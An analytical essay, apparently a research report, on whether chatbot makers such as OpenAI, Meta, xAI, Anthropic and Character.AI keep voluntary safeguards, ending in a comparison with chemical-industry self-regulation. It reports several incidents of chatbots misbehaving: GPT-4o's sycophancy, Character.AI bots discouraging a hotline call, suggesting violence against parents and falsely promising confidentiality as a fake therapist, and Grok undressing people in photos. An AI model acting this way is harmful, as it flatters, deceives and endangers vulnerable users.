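Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reports that Altman defended erotica in ChatGPT by comparing it to R-rated films, which adults may watch and children may not. The businessman Mark Cuban predicted that the plan would hurt OpenAI, because parents who doubted its age checks would keep their children off ChatGPT. Amanda Askell, who works on ethical questions at Anthropic, was less worried about erotica than about romantic relationships with chatbots, which she thought would leave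 users vulnerable to the company behind them. By that reasoning, the riskier announcement that week was Altman's statement that a new version of ChatGPT would act like a friend, and seem very human, if a user wanted it to.

Nobody has published a forecast of what erotica would have earned. Altman suggested that it would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2025) was more doubtful, citing Civitai, an AI art platform that had deliberately allowed mature content and found it hard to make money from it.

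OpenAI postponed the launch of its "adult mode" from December to the first quarter of 2026, then delayed it again in early March. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* said the company was prioritizing things like the model's intelligence and personality. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

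### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI's advisory council opposed the plan in January, and one member warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI continued for about two more months, so the council's vote did not stop the plan by itself. The vote may have helped stop it later, because the Wall Street Journal revealed it after the early March delay and before OpenAI shelved the plan, which gave critics inside and outside the company a memorable argument.

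Some staff also warned of compulsive use, of users drifting towards more extreme material, and of chatbots displacing real relationships. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, told colleagues that she opposed the plan. OpenAI fired her in January. According to Futurism, the company accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The plan still failed after she left.

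*OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some investors asked why OpenAI would endanger its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". At the time, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that same week it listed them for investors among the main risks to its business. In the earlier game between two firms, this corresponds to a small gain and a large expected loss from dropping the safeguard. The investors' objection depended on how much money OpenAI stood to make, so they might well have pushed the other way if erotica had promised to double its revenue.

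The faulty age checks explain the delays better than they explain the final decision. The Financial Times reported an error rate of roughly 10%, and The Wall Street Journal reported 12% for minors. OpenAI replied, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. But OpenAI had a better age check available than prediction. It already asked adults wrongly placed in the teen version to prove their age with a selfie, and it could have required the same of everyone who wanted erotica. Many adults would presumably have refused, which would have shrunk an already small market and strengthened the investors' objection.

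Engineers also had trouble building ChatGPT's adult mode. They had trained OpenAI's models to avoid sexual content, and when they used data that included it, the models also produced scenarios involving incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. OpenAI had planned some protections, such as training the model to discourage exclusive emotional dependence, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*, though it isn't clear how a chatbot would do that well while playing a romantic partner.

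The main alternative to these explanations is that OpenAI was cutting back on consumer experiments in general. Two days before the news about erotica, it announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney then collapsed. TechSpot notes that OpenAI explained both decisions as a way to concentrate on other products. Investors reportedly wanted a "super app" that combined ChatGPT with coding tools for businesses. TechRadar's *‘This was never just about sex’* adds that a company considering a stock market listing has little tolerance for scandal, although OpenAI had not announced a listing.

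The order of events favours the commercial explanations. Advisers and staff objected while the plan was going ahead, and OpenAI dropped it when it was also dropping other consumer products. But the investors may have complained months earlier without press coverage, and the advisers' warnings were part of why the product seemed not worth the risk. A change of priorities also doesn't explain why OpenAI now says it wants long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before it decides.

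OpenAI has not renounced its plan for an "Adult Mode" in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports internal discussions about scrapping it entirely, but the company's stated position was that it would wait for the research. In September 2026, eleven months after OpenAI announced the end of its restrictions on erotica, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date and that the restrictions still applied.

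### The model that users wanted back

With GPT-4o, the pressure came from existing users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users. Before the launch, a few expert testers had felt that something was off, and OpenAI had its own rule on sycophancy. The company weighed both against test users' approval and chose to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

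OpenAI's withdrawal of the update three days later is weak evidence that safeguards hold under commercial pressure, because by then its most vocal users were mocking the update and OpenAI had little to lose. The pressure was greater before the launch, when caution meant giving up a version that brought people back every day, and OpenAI released it anyway.

In August 2025 OpenAI released a safer model, GPT-5, and users objected. It validated people less than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusions. A Stanford laboratory working with Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though not at noticing harmful patterns over a long conversation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found large improvements in simulated crises, except when users described feeling addicted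 to chatbots. Addiction is the problem most closely tied to engagement, but one weak result doesn't show that commercial motives were the cause.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5 and set off what Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the largest user backlash in the company's history. It reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and brought the old model back for paying customers. A small group of subscribers was enough to change the decision, even though the business did not seem to be in danger. Altman told reporters that revenue from developers had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the launch and that only "a very small percentage" of users had intense relationships with a model.

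OpenAI had not presented the removal of GPT-4o as a safety measure, so it would be unfair to call the reversal a broken promise. Altman said the company had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome an upgrade. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to the new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, which are ordinary reasons to keep an old product for a while. OpenAI also restored the model only for paying users, and free users stayed with GPT-5. The result was still odd for safety, because anyone attached enough to GPT-4o to pay for it could have it back, and OpenAI had the most reason to worry about the most attached users.

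In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman said the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a choice of personalities, including a friendly one. It later added controls for warmth and enthusiasm with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

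OpenAI made the model's tone warmer, as users had asked, but seems to have kept safeguards that many of them disliked. On the competition argument, those safeguards should have weakened at this point. The October update that trained the model against emotional reliance came out in the same month as the Code Orange, and in February 2026 GPT-4o's admirers were still complaining about the guardrails in GPT-5.2. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, describes these as measures to detect possible health concerns and to discourage the kind of relationship those users had formed with the older model. The complaints suggest that the measures were working and that they lost OpenAI some goodwill. Nobody outside the company has measured whether the friendlier tone undoes part of the protection.

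OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated at about 100,000 people. Users protested again, sending thousands of messages to the live chat of a podcast while Altman was a guest, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. OpenAI wrote that newer models now had the warmth users wanted and that it preferred to work on the models most people used. It did not give safety as the reason. If it had retired GPT-4o to protect users, it would also have had reason to end developer access, which was still available and which some users relied on to build their own versions at home.

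Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said the retirement was taking a support system away from some users, who might grieve as they would for a friend. OpenAI gave users two weeks' notice in 2026, compared with none in August 2025. Waiting had made the decision cheaper for the company and probably somewhat easier on users, but it also left the most devoted users with another six months of a model that OpenAI had described as too flattering.

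### A promise about time spent

Three days before it released GPT-5, OpenAI published *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which said, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention." The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI introduced break reminders for long sessions the same day.

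That addition matters because daily use can rise while time spent falls. Suppose 100 people each use ChatGPT for 40 minutes a day, three days a week. Each spends 120 minutes a week on it, and about 43 of them use it on an average day. If they all switch to 15 minutes every day, each person's weekly time falls to 105 minutes, but the number of daily users rises to 100. A company could pursue the second pattern and truthfully say that it was not maximising time spent. The Code Orange goal of 5% more daily users was therefore consistent with the wording of the August statement, though a reader who took that statement as a promise not to chase engagement would feel misled.

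In January 2026 OpenAI made its promise firmer, just as it became more expensive to keep. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced that the company would test advertisements on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, its $8-a-month subscription. Its principles included "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and a commitment to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. OpenAI also promised that advertisements would not influence answers, that it would not sell conversations to advertisers and that users would always have some way to avoid advertisements.

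Advertising gives OpenAI the same reason to prolong conversations that other ad-funded apps have to prolong use. Advertisers can pay per view or per click, according to OpenAI's guidance for them, and the system chooses ads partly based on the current conversation.

Some of the limits OpenAI set for its advertising test do cost it money. It said it would not show ads to anyone it knew or predicted to be under 18, though minors whom the system takes for adults would still see them. It also said it would not show ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. Its advertising policies initially restrict ads in sensitive areas such as dating, which lonely users might be especially likely to click. When the test began, OpenAI explained that users of the free version could turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day, so those who choose this also spend less time using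 the product.

In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model's answers if a company trained it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI promises that its answers are independent of advertising, but users can't check this because the company doesn't publish its reward signals or A/B test results. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has broken its other promise, not to optimise for time spent. But its advertising was less than a year old in December 2026, and this second promise will be harder to keep if the business comes to depend on advertising. An auditor could check it by reading the criteria OpenAI uses to choose between two versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI would be breaking the promise if time spent or the number of messages counted in a version's favour.

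### Looser rules at Meta and xAI

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The document, which Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved, described romantic or sensual conversation with a child as acceptable. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called such passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Reuters also reported that Mark Zuckerberg had complained to staff that safety restrictions were making the chatbots boring.

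Once the rule was public, Meta accepted limits it could have adopted earlier. Within weeks it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or have romantic conversations with them. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls. Both steps risked driving away young users. But the leak had also prompted senators and state attorneys general to get involved, so Meta's behaviour can't show whether embarrassment alone would have been enough.

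xAI treated fewer restrictions as a selling point. After the anime companion came an image and video tool with a "Spicy" mode. Around the start of 2026, users had Grok, its chatbot, undress people in photographs, including some minors, and post the results on the social network X. The company first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature while keeping those who paid for it. Days later, with regulators in several countries investigating, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. xAI had given up part of a popular feature only after the harm had become an international scandal.

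OpenAI and Musk's xAI complicate the idea that competitors force each other's standards down. xAI sold sexualised chatbots from July 2025 onwards, and OpenAI planned to follow but later shelved the plan. xAI's example may have tempted OpenAI, but the scandal around Grok two months before OpenAI dropped its plan could equally have served as a warning.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Keeping a promise about catastrophic risk can put a company at a disadvantage, because rivals can get ahead while it pauses work on new models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties safety measures to a model's abilities. In early versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe, regardless of what anyone else did.

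Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise when it revised the policy in February 2026. It now said it would delay development if it considered itself the leader of the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. It also promised to publish more about risks and to at least match its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. The commitment was eroded by repeal, and Kaplan's reason fits the competition argument almost exactly. Anthropic did make the change openly, and a promise that a company no longer means to keep is of little use. But the new condition lets a company that has fallen slightly behind continue development however great the danger.

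Nine months later Anthropic slowed down, even though it had weakened its promise to do so. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse were better. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Someone who studied only the text of the promise would have missed this.

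The sacrifice may have been modest. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic had also just raised an enormous sum on the stock market, so it could afford a six-week delay. The pause on releases, however, has no fixed end and could become more expensive. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made a similar decision in September, when it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. Both companies can evidently accept a delay, but neither case shows that they would accept losing users for years to a less scrupulous rival, which a safeguard against emotional dependence might require.

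### When safeguards held

| Safeguard | Price of keeping it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on erotica | New users and revenue it hoped for | Planned to drop it, then kept it |
| OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, April 2025 | A version that brought users back more often | Launched that version, then withdrew it |
| GPT-5 in place of GPT-4o, August 2025 | A revolt by paying users | Restored GPT-4o for them |
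| Retirement of GPT-4o, February 2026 | Protests from a small group | Went ahead |
| Limits on romantic talk with minors at Meta | Less engagement among teenagers | Permitted it until a leak, then tightened the rules |
| Limits on sexual images at xAI | Less use of a popular feature | Tightened them after a scandal |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Falling behind rivals | Made it conditional, then delayed training anyway |

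Safeguards held when keeping them lost few users or little revenue compared with the trouble that dropping them would bring. OpenAI's investors saw little money in erotica, and by February 2026 few people still used GPT-4o. This fits the game between two firms better than the idea that promises alone have much effect. OpenAI kept its ban on erotica after announcing it would lift it, and its written rule against sycophancy did not prevent the April launch.

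It also mattered whether users were losing something they already had. OpenAI had never officially offered erotica, so adults who wanted it lost no existing product when the company shelved the plan. GPT-4o's users lost a familiar favourite, and OpenAI restored it within a day in August 2025. A company that wants its safeguards to last should therefore build them in before users grow attached to a product without them. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors did take away something existing users valued, but the company was already facing lawsuits over deaths.

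Publicity often determined when companies acted. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update after users ridiculed it, and Meta removed its rule on children after a journalist asked about it. A change that makes a chatbot slightly more clingy, or an age check slightly more lenient, may never attract such attention. The safeguards most likely to erode are probably those whose weakening outsiders can't see, which is also why they are missing from the table.

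Counting how many safeguards held in these seven cases would be misleading, because the cases are not a random sample. They became public because someone leaked a document, gave an interview or complained loudly, and OpenAI appears so often partly because journalists watch it closely. Suppose companies had 100 safeguards that lost them users or revenue, and kept 80 of them. If the press learned of 5% of those they kept and 40% of those they dropped, it would report four kept and eight dropped. Readers would conclude that companies drop two thirds of such safeguards, when the true share is one fifth. The bias could also run the other way, since companies announce when they show restraint but seldom announce that they have loosened a filter.

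## What became of Character.AI's promises when it failed

The companies in those cases all stayed in business. Character.AI gave up more than most of them in November 2025, when it stopped letting minors chat freely with the invented characters and imitation celebrities on its app. Less than a year later it was bankrupt, and a Delaware court must now decide who gets the app. The sale tests whether a promise still holds after the company that made it fails. The filings also describe in unusual detail the company's finances while it was keeping its promise.

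### The lawsuits and the ban

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in 2021, after Google declined to release a chatbot they had worked on there. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes Shazeer as saying that large companies worried about products that could say anything, and that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". The app became very popular with children, and the company claimed it was safe for anyone aged 13 or over.

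In October 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died that year after months of intimate conversations with its chatbots. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that soon afterwards Futurism found many chatbots on the app devoted to suicide. Some chatbots' descriptions advertised skill in "suicide prevention", and one chatbot discouraged a tester from contacting a real hotline. Two Texas families sued in December 2024, alleging among other things that a chatbot had suggested that killing one's parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time.

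On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from "open-ended" chat by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually reduce that limit. It would also introduce a new system for checking ages. The company partly attributed the change to questions from regulators and said it hoped to set a precedent.

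Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, told TIME that the timing of the ban had nothing to do with the lawsuits. He cited new research on sycophancy and how little anyone knew about the long-term effects of talking to chatbots. He accepted that the ban might drive users away, saying "if it means some users churn, then some users churn". But he expected to bring typed chat back for minors once the technology had improved, so the ban was not a permanent commitment.

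### What minors could still do

The ban covered only open chats. Minors could still watch and modify AI-generated videos, and eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that they would be able to make images and reread their old chats. The company soon added Stories, in which a teenager picks characters and a genre, then makes choices that come up in the plot. According to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025), the company said that Stories avoided the risks of free conversation and would not reuse sensitive material from old chats.

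Kentucky sued the company and its founders on 8 January 2026, about six weeks after the ban was due to take full effect. The state alleged that Stories let minors set up violent scenes and scenes of explicit and romantic relationships. It also alleged that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate, although the company said it had a system for checking ages. No court has ruled on these allegations. The company had promised to keep minors out of open-ended chat, so if the allegation about birthdates is accurate, its safeguard failed. Stories arguably complied with the wording of the promise, but many parents would not have expected it to allow romantic scenes.

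The company may also have missed its 25 November deadline for banning minors from open-ended chat. In a sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court, its current chief executive, Colin Adams, described several months of restrictions, beginning in October 2025, that eventually eliminated minors' access.

Also in January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had sued as well, agreed to settle her case and several others brought by families, on undisclosed terms. The settlements ended those cases before a jury could decide whether the app was defective, but they did not bind the states. By October, 46 states and territories were investigating the company, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*.

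The company does not seem to have relaxed the ban as its money ran out. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that it announced further measures during 2026, including resources for users who expressed suicidal thoughts and closer monitoring of conversations. This is some evidence that the commitment was durable, since a firm near failure has less reason to care about its future reputation. But with so many regulators watching, reopening chat to minors would have been reckless even for a company months from closing.

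### Whether the ban sank the company

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Most of the figures below come from Adams's declaration, as reported in Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The 2025 revenue figure is a target reported in eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

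| Period | Computing costs per month | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million from subscriptions in January |
| 2025 | $10 million | About $4.2 million by December, if the company met its target |
| January to August 2026 | $7.0 million on average | $5.3 million in August, its highest ever |

The company was therefore losing money heavily long before the ban. In 2025 it spent more than twice as much on computing alone as it hoped to be earning by the end of the year. Its revenue peaked nine months after the ban, helped by advertising, which grew from $0.5 million a month in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. The company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month at that point, which it described as an improvement.

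Revenue might have grown faster without the ban, but the company has published no estimate of what it lost, so user numbers are only a rough guide. Before the ban, the app had about 20 million monthly users, of whom around 10%, or 2 million, were under 18. The declaration gives 12 million monthly users, a fall of 8 million. Even if every known minor left, 6 million other people did too. Some may have been minors posing as adults, or adults put off by age checks. Others may have disliked the advertisements or the cheaper models the company adopted. The comparison is unreliable because, as Rijo points out, the declaration does not specify whether the 12 million figure dates from before or after the ban.

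If minors would have provided 10% of revenue, in line with their share of users, the company would have earned about $0.6 million more in August 2026 without the ban. If the ban removed a third of potential revenue because many more minors had posed as adults, the company would have earned about $2.7 million more without it, but still lost over $5 million that month.

The ban may have reduced the company's losses. With 12 million users, average monthly computing costs of $7 million were about 58 cents per user, while revenue in the company's best month was about 44 cents per user. On those averages, each user who left reduced costs slightly more than revenue. The figures for minors could differ, since they may have used the app more or bought fewer subscriptions, and Stories and videos also cost money to run. Losing users can also hurt a young company because investors often pay for growth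 long before profit. Still, the ban looks like a weaker test of durability than it seemed when Anand announced it, because the company was probably losing money on the users it gave up.

Legal trouble did more damage, though it was not the main expense. From January to August 2026, the company spent an average of $9.5 million a month on computing and staff alone. Even with no legal bills, it would have lost roughly $4 million in its best month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, also concludes from the filings that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

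But many AI companies lose money and survive as long as investors keep funding them. Adams told the court that litigation worried potential investors. Many employees also left because they doubted that the company would last. The best-known lawsuits concerned harm to children before the ban, when they could still chat freely. So weak safeguards in the company's early years probably contributed more to its failure than the strict ban it adopted at the end. This supports part of the business case for safeguards, since the company eventually lost its funding because it had neglected them. But children were harmed in the years before the market reacted.

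### What a buyer takes on

The company filed under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces the official sale notice, in which the company says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A buyer on those terms gets the app, the brand and the AI models, but only the debts it agrees to take on. People with claims against the old company must generally seek payment from the sale proceeds.

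A self-imposed commitment has less protection than a debt. The company's promise to keep minors out of open-ended chat gives nobody a claim to a share of the sale proceeds, and it doesn't bind the new owner unless the sale contract or the court's order includes it.

On 14 October, attorneys general for 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any buyer of Character.AI's app would have to meet nine conditions. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these included effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers, and a ban on training models on chats beyond what users had consented to. The company then circulated a draft contract for bidders. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of the nine conditions in it.

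On 16 November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC signed a fuller version of the contract, with an opening bid of $10 million, in which Character Technologies made statements about users' consent, age checks and minors. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) shows that those statements expire when the sale closes, and that the buyer commits to no privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also requires a court order that lets users' chats move without further consent, shields the buyer from liability for earlier conversations, and adds no duties beyond those the buyer has accepted.

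### The privacy policy and the ombudsman

In bankruptcy, promises about personal data get more protection than promises about safety. If the privacy policy in force when a company files forbids passing personal data to outsiders, the company can sell the data only if the sale fits the policy or the court approves it. Before approving the sale, the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman and find that no one has shown the sale would break other laws. No similar rule covers a promise to ban open-ended chat for minors.

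Much therefore depends on what Character.AI's privacy policy allowed, which is disputed. The states say that the company told users it would not sell their personal information. When it filed for bankruptcy, the company told users that the policy still protected them and that its practices had not changed, and reminded them that they could delete their accounts or export their data. The US Trustee's office, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, called the policy "ambiguous", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) quotes a clearer promise from a chatbot on the app, which posed as a therapist during a consumer groups' test and told the tester that anything shared there "stays just between you and me". The company presumably never approved that promise, but a distressed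 teenager could not have known that.

The court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman after the states asked for one. This independent expert reviews any sale involving chats, accounts or AI models, reports to the judge on the privacy risks and proposes protections, but cannot veto the sale.

### Why the states objected

By late November, attorneys general for 41 states and the District of Columbia had objected to the proposed sale to Smirks and Pangs. The sale included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, of which 2.1 million belonged to users registered as minors. Some of those users had told chatbots about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the buyer would also get internet addresses, location-related data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged.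 If the company created those scores to protect vulnerable people, it could now sell a list of those people that its own safeguard had produced.

The states argued that their laws barred the company from selling such information, especially chats that were sensitive or that users had written as minors. They pointed out that the contract would not require the buyer to honour requests to delete data. They also argued that anyone taking over the app would need the safeguards that state laws on consumer protection and companion chatbots require. North Carolina's attorney general warned that a future owner could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors.

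The buyer's identity added to their concerns. Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, one day before Character Technologies chose it as the opening bidder. Character Technologies asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would expose the backer's investment strategy. Giella reports that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The US Trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder, and the judge approved it. The approval did not settle whether Character Technologies could sell the chats, or on what terms.

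Before the auction, Jones wrote that the court should pause the sale of the data and the models until it had established how the company built them. If the company trained its models on conversations it had no right to collect, removing those conversations from the sale would still leave the buyer with models trained on them.

### The final bid

The auction changed both the price and the treatment of minors' data.

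| | Opening bid in November | Winning bid in December |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder | Smirks and Pangs | Smirks and Pangs |
| Price | $10 million in cash, plus some liabilities | Over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash |
| Accounts registered to minors | In the sale, according to the states | Excluded, according to the company |
| Buyer's promises on safety | None in the contract | A public statement |

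The cash figure comes from The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and the total from the company's 2 December announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney separately won a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology for $20 million, which excludes users' data.

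Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of data to a data buyer. It says Smirks and Pangs will keep the app running, and that chats will move with it so users can still reach their accounts, characters and histories. This matters to adults who have spent years on their stories, because the company had warned that it would wind the app down if nobody bought it as a going concern. The company also says that no accounts of users under 18, or their data, will go to the buyer. According to the announcement, Smirks and Pangs intends to maintain the "high safety and privacy standards" that Character.AI says it has followed so far. Adams said user safety had remained a priority throughout the sale.

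Excluding minors' accounts is a real concession, but the price rose despite it, so the buyer evidently wanted the app even without them. However, the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to minors. If a 14-year-old registered as an adult to keep chatting, those conversations could still be transferred to the buyer. The announcement also refers to users who are under 18, while the states want to protect anything that users wrote as minors. If someone confided in a chatbot at 16 and is now 19, the states' definition would cover those messages, but the company's might not.

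The statement on safety is a new self-imposed commitment, and a weak one. It doesn't mention open-ended chat for minors or set any standard an outsider could test. Smirks and Pangs can go back on it later, and because the company was formed in November, it has almost no reputation of its own to lose. It would also inherit an app that was losing millions of dollars a month, based on the figures for 2026.

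Judge Brendan Shannon had not ruled on either sale by 5 December and was due to consider both at hearings on 7 and 8 December. The company hoped to complete them around the end of the month. If the judge made the limits on minors a condition of the sale, they would become a legal duty. But the terms signed in November allowed the buyer to refuse duties it had not accepted, and the app might then go to the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC. If he approved the sale without that condition, the new owner could bring back open-ended chat for minors wherever state law allowed it.

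## Did legal pressure produce the safeguards that exist?

If the Delaware court makes Character.AI's limits on minors a condition of the sale, it will be clear why the new owner keeps them. The causes of most other safeguards are harder to establish, because companies adopted them while families were suing and legislators were drafting bills. People who think safeguards last only under the threat of law attribute them to those lawsuits and bills. Older industries have longer records, and in a few of them researchers could measure what companies did after making a promise.

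### Chemical companies that promised to improve

The US chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, about five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

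King and Lenox used the emissions reports that US factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those firms belonged to the programme, and they owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, so that they could compare members with non-members that made similar products.

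Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and afterwards they improved no faster. In some tests they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between firms, so the researchers were cautious about saying that membership did harm. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

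Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen a large improvement and probably credited Responsible Care. In a later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared members' plants with statistically similar non-member plants from 1988 to 2001, and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

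King and Lenox think some firms joined for protection. Membership made a dirty company look like a clean one, and after an accident the company could say it had followed accepted practice. They contrast this with the US nuclear industry, whose own safety institute seems to have worked well. The institute twice passed its findings on a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. There were also few nuclear operators, and regulation limited competition among them.

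There is less evidence on whether the sanctions added later rescued Responsible Care. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King argues that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and often on third parties to check compliance. King also cites a federal report as saying that this research helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. But both sets of emissions data come mostly from the years before outsiders checked members, so they can't show what the checks achieved.

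Chatbot companies resemble the chemical firms in one important respect. Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes on members only in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves. The White House pledges of 2023 also left each company to judge its own progress. There are about as few leading chatbot makers as there were nuclear operators, which should make it easier for them to watch one another, but they compete much harder. No chatbot company has to file a yearly count of harmful conversations, so nobody could repeat the chemical plant study on chatbots today.

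### Inspection and explicit threats

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

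These results support only part of the threat view. Legal surveillance made promises more reliable, but promises made under direct threat were less reliable, perhaps because a company will agree to whatever ends the threat. If chatbot companies behave similarly, a safeguard announced a week after a lawsuit deserves more suspicion than one announced without such pressure. A pending bill also does little to make a company keep its promises unless somebody inspects the product.

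The comparison is imperfect because those facilities already had legal duties and were promising to help enforce them. In 2025 the law didn't require most chatbot safeguards. Adam's Law will make the position of chatbots more like that of those facilities, but its first audit reports aren't due until 2029.

### The Television Code

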